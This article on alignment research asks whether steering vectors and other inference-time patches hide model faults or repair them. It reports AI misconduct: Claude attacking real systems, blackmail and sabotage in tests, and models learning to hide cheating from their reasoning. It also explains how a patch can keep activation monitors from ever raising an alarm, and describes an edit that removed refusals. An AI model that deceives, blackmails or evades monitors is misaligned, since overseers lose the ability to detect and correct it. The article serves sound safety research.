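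Steering is worth its extra testing when a developer controls the model and prompts have failed or are easy for users to override. It fits best where the behaviour is a general disposition, such as sycophancy, and the right strength varies between uses. It can also supplement a prompt. In each case the developer should compare it with the best available prompt on the target behaviour, long answers and hostile inputs.

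## Do they hide problems that should be fixed in training?

Inference-time interventions usually do hide problems that should be fixed in training. A patch is an intervention left on in a deployed model to correct a known fault, and it leaves the cause of the fault in the weights. In the closest direct comparison, steering a model during fine-tuning and then removing the vector did much less damage than steering it after fine-tuning. But training can hide faults too, and a temporary patch can be useful while developers look for the cause.

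The worry about patches combines four claims:

- The fault stays in the weights.
- Tests run with the patch on reveal little about the model without it.
- Later fine-tuning can undo the patch, and people who receive only the weights may never get it.
- Once the symptom is weaker, developers have less reason to look for the cause.

### What remains under a patch

Switching off a steering vector restores the original model, including its fault. The vector's effect also seems to depend on the vector staying present through most of the model's layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, while keeping what the layers in between had computed in response. The effect did not survive the subtraction, which suggests that those layers had not turned the addition into a lasting change.

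In all 14 cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came at layers 22 to 24 or later in Qwen, and at layers 18 to 25 or later in Llama. The cases were word tasks rather than safety behaviours, but the results suggest that the effect of steering does not quickly become self-sustaining.

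Constant steering also can't erase information at the layer where it acts. A linear probe multiplies the activation h by its weights w and adds a constant b. On the same text, its score after steering is

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + αw·v

The last term is the same for every activation, so all scores shift by the same amount and the gap between faulty and sound answers doesn't change. Ablation, by contrast, removes whatever lies along v, although the model may hold the same information along other directions.

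Information can also survive when a network's output shows no trace of it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) showed this in a small network that suppressed one of its outputs. The output unit was a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose such a unit computes 3 when a feature is present and 1 when it is absent, and a bias of −4 lowers these to −1 and −3. The unit then outputs zero in both cases, but its values before the ReLU still differ. In the experiment, restoring one bias from an earlier version of the network brought back part of the output. The paper warns that large language models may not behave the same way.

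*Representation Without Control* (2026) stresses that a model may never use what a probe can read, so finding a trait with a probe does not prove that the trait will return. The more convincing test is to switch the patch off, or try to defeat it, and see what the model does.

### Which model do the tests describe?

A model can behave very differently with and without its patch, so developers need to test both versions. People will often end up using the unpatched one. A conditional patch stays off whenever its detector misses a fault, and colleagues may start training the next model from the unpatched weights.

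A patch can also interfere with monitoring. Suppose a probe gives deceptive answers a score of 4 and honest ones a score of 1, and raises an alarm above 2.5. If a patch lowers every score by 3, deceptive answers score 1 and honest ones −2. The probe still separates the two equally well, but the alarm never goes off. A developer who adds a patch has to recalibrate any monitor that reads activations at or after the patched layer.

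This matters more as models do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic's interpretability team now works on monitors that inspect activations directly, because reading a model's text may catch fewer problems in the future.

### How a patch gets lost

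Anyone who downloads a model's weights without the code that adds the vector gets the unpatched model. Developers can avoid this by writing the intervention into the weights. A constant vector fits into a bias term, as Li and colleagues showed, and an ablation fits into the matrices that write to the residual stream:

W' = W − a × d(dᵀW)

Here W is the original matrix, d is the unit-length direction to remove, and a sets how much of it to remove. When a is 1, the new matrix produces the same output as the original matrix followed by ablation.

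In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits survive ordinary fine-tuning. They used five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights and two edits, one that removed refusals of harmful requests and one that made brief answers even shorter. They then trained the edited models either on example answers or by reinforcement learning, where another model scores the answers. The table shows averages over the five models.

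| Stage | Refusals of harmful requests | Length of brief answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| Edit, then training on examples | 61% | 68.6 |
| Edit, then reinforcement learning | 7% | 59.4 |

On average, training on examples undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusals, even though only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. The same training barely changed how often unedited models refused, so the recovery came from counteracting the edit. Results varied widely between models, with Llama 3 8B keeping 56% of the edit's effect and SOLAR 10.7B keeping none.

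Fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit, even where refusals came back completely. The models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way, which the experiment did not identify. A developer who only checked that the edit was still in the weights would wrongly conclude that it was still working.

Reinforcement learning preserved both edits, but it used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that one kind of training is safer than the other. Glass and colleagues think the content of the data matters more than the kind of training. The examples rewarded refusing, but few rewarded long answers.

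In this experiment, fine-tuning restored a safeguard that the researchers had removed. It could presumably weaken a helpful patch in the same way. For example, an edit against sycophancy might fail after a customer fine-tunes the model on flattering answers. The researchers did not test whether a behaviour instilled by training would have lasted longer. They recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training, and keeping the vector separate where possible so that developers can recompute it.

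### Finding the cause

There is little direct evidence that patches make developers less curious, but it is plausible because failures often prompt investigations. Lindsey describes a growing need to find the root causes of misaligned behaviour after several incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems. A patch that had prevented those incidents might also have delayed the search for their causes.

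However, the direction used in a patch can help with that search. The best evidence comes from persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. Their method starts from the name and description of a trait, such as "evil". A language model writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and the persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of responses. The process is automatic, so developers don't have to collect examples by hand.

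The researchers used these vectors to predict which training data would give a model an unwanted trait. For each training example, they compared the response in the data with the one the model would have written itself:

projection difference = projection of the training response onto v − projection of the model's own response onto v

If the training response has a projection of 6 and the model's own response has a projection of 2, the difference is 4, so training on that example would probably strengthen the trait. The average difference across a dataset predicted well whether training on it would change the model's personality.

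The vector also worked on a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models fine-tuned on the examples with the highest scores showed more of the trait than models fine-tuned on random ones, even after another language model removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. The vector could therefore find harmful training data that reading the text would miss. It can't help when the fault comes from something other than the training data, or when nobody kept the data.

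### Steering during training instead

If developers want to use a dataset that they know will give a model an unwanted trait, they can try preventative steering. They add the vector for that trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Runjin Chen and colleagues argue that the vector already supplies the trait needed to fit the data, so the weights don't have to change as much to produce it.

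*Persona Vectors* tested steering on datasets that gave models bad traits, including one of wrong answers to maths problems. Training on the wrong answers made the model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up. Steering against the traits after training reversed these changes but made the model less capable. Preventative steering, which pushes the model toward the traits during training, also limited them, and it preserved MMLU scores better than steering after training.

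A follow-up experiment from the same project compared the two methods on a more ordinary task, teaching a model new facts. This can make a model hallucinate more, because it is trained to state things that its earlier training did not support. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each written as 20 question-answer pairs. They tested the model on each fact with reworded questions, and measured hallucination on 20 separate questions with ten answers each.

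| Model | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered against hallucination | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |

The last two rows show the results at the strengths that returned hallucination to its level before fine-tuning. Of the 87 points of accuracy gained from fine-tuning, steering after fine-tuning kept 31 and preventative steering kept 73. Steering after fine-tuning also substantially lowered MMLU accuracy, which preventative steering largely preserved.

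The model steered after training still had the new facts in its weights, since switching off the vector would restore its accuracy to 93%. The vector probably suppressed the new facts along with invented ones, and the drop in MMLU suggests that it also did some general damage. Whatever the cause, the vector blocked much of what the developers had trained the model to do.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the patch, because the researchers steered every layer and a more selective method might have lost less. They also compared only these two remedies. Adding examples that teach the model to admit ignorance might have worked as well as preventative steering.

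### What preventative steering costs

One reader of the original paper questioned whether preventative steering preserves capability. The reader estimated that a steering strength of 1 lowered the evil score from about 90 to 50 but also cut MMLU accuracy from about 58% to 50%. If those estimates are right, removing less than half of the trait would not justify the lost accuracy.

Later checks on harmless data were more encouraging. The model scored 72.4% on MMLU before fine-tuning. After training on correct medical answers, it scored 68.8%, but it scored 72.3% when the researchers added the evil vector at a strength of 3 during that training. These results don't settle the objection, which was about harmful data.

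Preventative steering can also stop a model from learning other things in the training data. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on evil answers written entirely in capital letters, to test whether steering would block the evil but let the model learn the harmless habit. Without steering, the model scored 91.9 for evil and wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. With steering, the evil score fell to 37.5, but the share of capitals fell to about half. Stronger steering blocked both almost completely. A developer using this method therefore needs to check that the model has still learned the useful part of the data.

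### Why adding a bad trait can prevent it

Suppose that the training data fit best when the projection of the model's activations onto the evil direction is 5, and that it starts at 1. What happens in this simplified picture depends on the strength of the vector:

- Without steering, training raises the projection from 1 to 5.
- If the vector adds 3, the model has to supply only 2 itself. Its projection is 2 after the developers remove the vector.
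- If the vector adds 6, the total starts at 7, which is too high. Training lowers the model's own part to −1, so it ends up less evil than it started.

The last case matches what Grant and colleagues observed. They measured the gradient, which shows how training would change an activation to predict the data better. It pointed slightly towards the evil direction without steering (cosine similarity 0.012) and slightly away from it with the vector added (−0.021). Training with the vector lowered the model's own projection onto the evil direction by 7.0, whereas training without steering raised it by 5.7. This is evidence that the method changed the trait inside the model, and not only the model's answers.

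The original explanation is incomplete. If the vector worked only by supplying what was needed to fit the data, it should have made the data easier to predict. It did so at strengths up to about 1, but the protection kept improving at much higher strengths, where the vector made the data harder to predict.

To test whether the gradient's direction matters, the researchers changed it directly, without adding a vector. The table shows the evil score after training.

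| Training data | Gradient unchanged | Forced away from evil | Forced towards evil | Evil component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil answers | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Normal answers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Forcing the gradient away from evil during training almost completely prevented the trait, and forcing it towards evil produced the trait even when the model trained on normal answers. The same changes along a random direction had no effect. However, removing the gradient's evil component had almost no effect on its own, and when combined with preventative steering, it weakened the protection without eliminating it. The reversed gradient therefore only partly explains why preventative steering works.

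Preventative steering can also reduce a trait that a model already has. When the researchers continued to train a strongly evil model on evil data, its evil score ended 61.0 points lower with the method than without it. Developers may therefore be able to repair a model this way, though they would have to train it again.

Preventative steering doesn't work for every trait. When Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on data full of made-up answers, it lowered the model's hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. It had worked on the same model in the experiment with new facts, but that experiment used true statements and steered every layer, whereas Grant and colleagues steered only one.

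A prompt can have a similar effect. In inoculation prompting, developers train the model on examples that include an instruction asking for the bad trait, then leave the instruction out after training. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the evil score to 0.9, while preventative steering left it at 55.8. But on Qwen, prompts were much less effective at removing a trait the model already had.

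Both methods protect better in some contexts than in others. Much of the evil behavior that remained in Qwen appeared only when the system prompt matched the one used in training. A developer who tested the model with a different system prompt would have underestimated how much remained.

### Training can hide faults too

Training against a visible symptom can teach a model to conceal it. In the small experiments reported in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models only for admitting in their final answers that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning, and the researchers suspect the same would happen in more realistic settings. Training can be worse than a patch here because it changes the evidence developers would use to find the fault, and they can't undo it by switching off a vector.

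Training can also correct a fault too narrowly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research and framing others for crimes in fictional tests. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, misconduct fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

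Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the fault harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. Critics raise the same objection to patches.

Training the model on examples where it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked more widely. The model never had to act in a dilemma itself in these examples, but its misconduct on the original test fell about as much as it did with the larger set of scenarios, which was 28 times the size. The advice data also gave better results in the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

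These results show that training can do more than suppress a symptom, but they may not be typical, because the experiments used older models and focused on one family of faults. The effects of training are also hard to predict, and Lindsey says Anthropic increasingly needs research on its models' internals partly to anticipate those effects. Developers therefore can't assume that training against a fault has removed it.

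### When a temporary patch makes sense

The usual argument for a patch is that it is quick to make and easy to reverse. It is also easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model, because the only change is one list of numbers, added at a known layer and strength. A developer can measure the side effects, which the numbers don't reveal, by running the model with and without the patch.

For familiar faults, developers may soon be able to train a correction almost as quickly as they can build and test an inference-time patch. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods reduced the faults, carried over to new tests and larger models, and outperformed methods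 that experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop. Finding a good method still takes many attempts, and the approach requires a benchmark for the fault.

Patches are more useful for a new fault, when nobody knows the cause and waiting would put users at risk. To keep a temporary patch from becoming permanent by neglect, a developer can set a date to review it and keep running the unpatched model on the tests it failed. Those tests also show whether a later training run has fixed the fault, which the developer couldn't tell from the patched model alone.

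### What makes a fix a repair?

Whether a fix is stored in the weights is a poor guide to whether it corrects the underlying problem or only hides it. The behaviour that Glass and colleagues removed by editing weights came back even though the edits remained. Training Claude on scenarios like the test changed its weights but left much of the broader problem uncorrected. Preventative steering uses a vector during training, but the finished model doesn't need one.

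A better criterion is whether the behaviour stays corrected when conditions change. Developers can check this in three ways:

- Test the model in situations unlike those used to build the fix, including with adversarial prompts and different system prompts.
- Fine-tune a copy on ordinary data and repeat the tests.
- Remove anything added during generation and see whether the fault returns.

A steering vector used only during generation fails the last check whenever the unpatched model has the fault. An ablation written into the weights passes but may not survive further training. Preventative steering also passes, but its protection varied with the system prompt, and it is unclear how well it lasts through later fine-tuning. Of the methods described here, training on advice and on Claude's constitution has the best evidence, because it worked in unfamiliar situations and its benefits survived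 further training. Even so, it reduced blackmail only to 19% in one experiment, so it doesn't always fix a problem completely.
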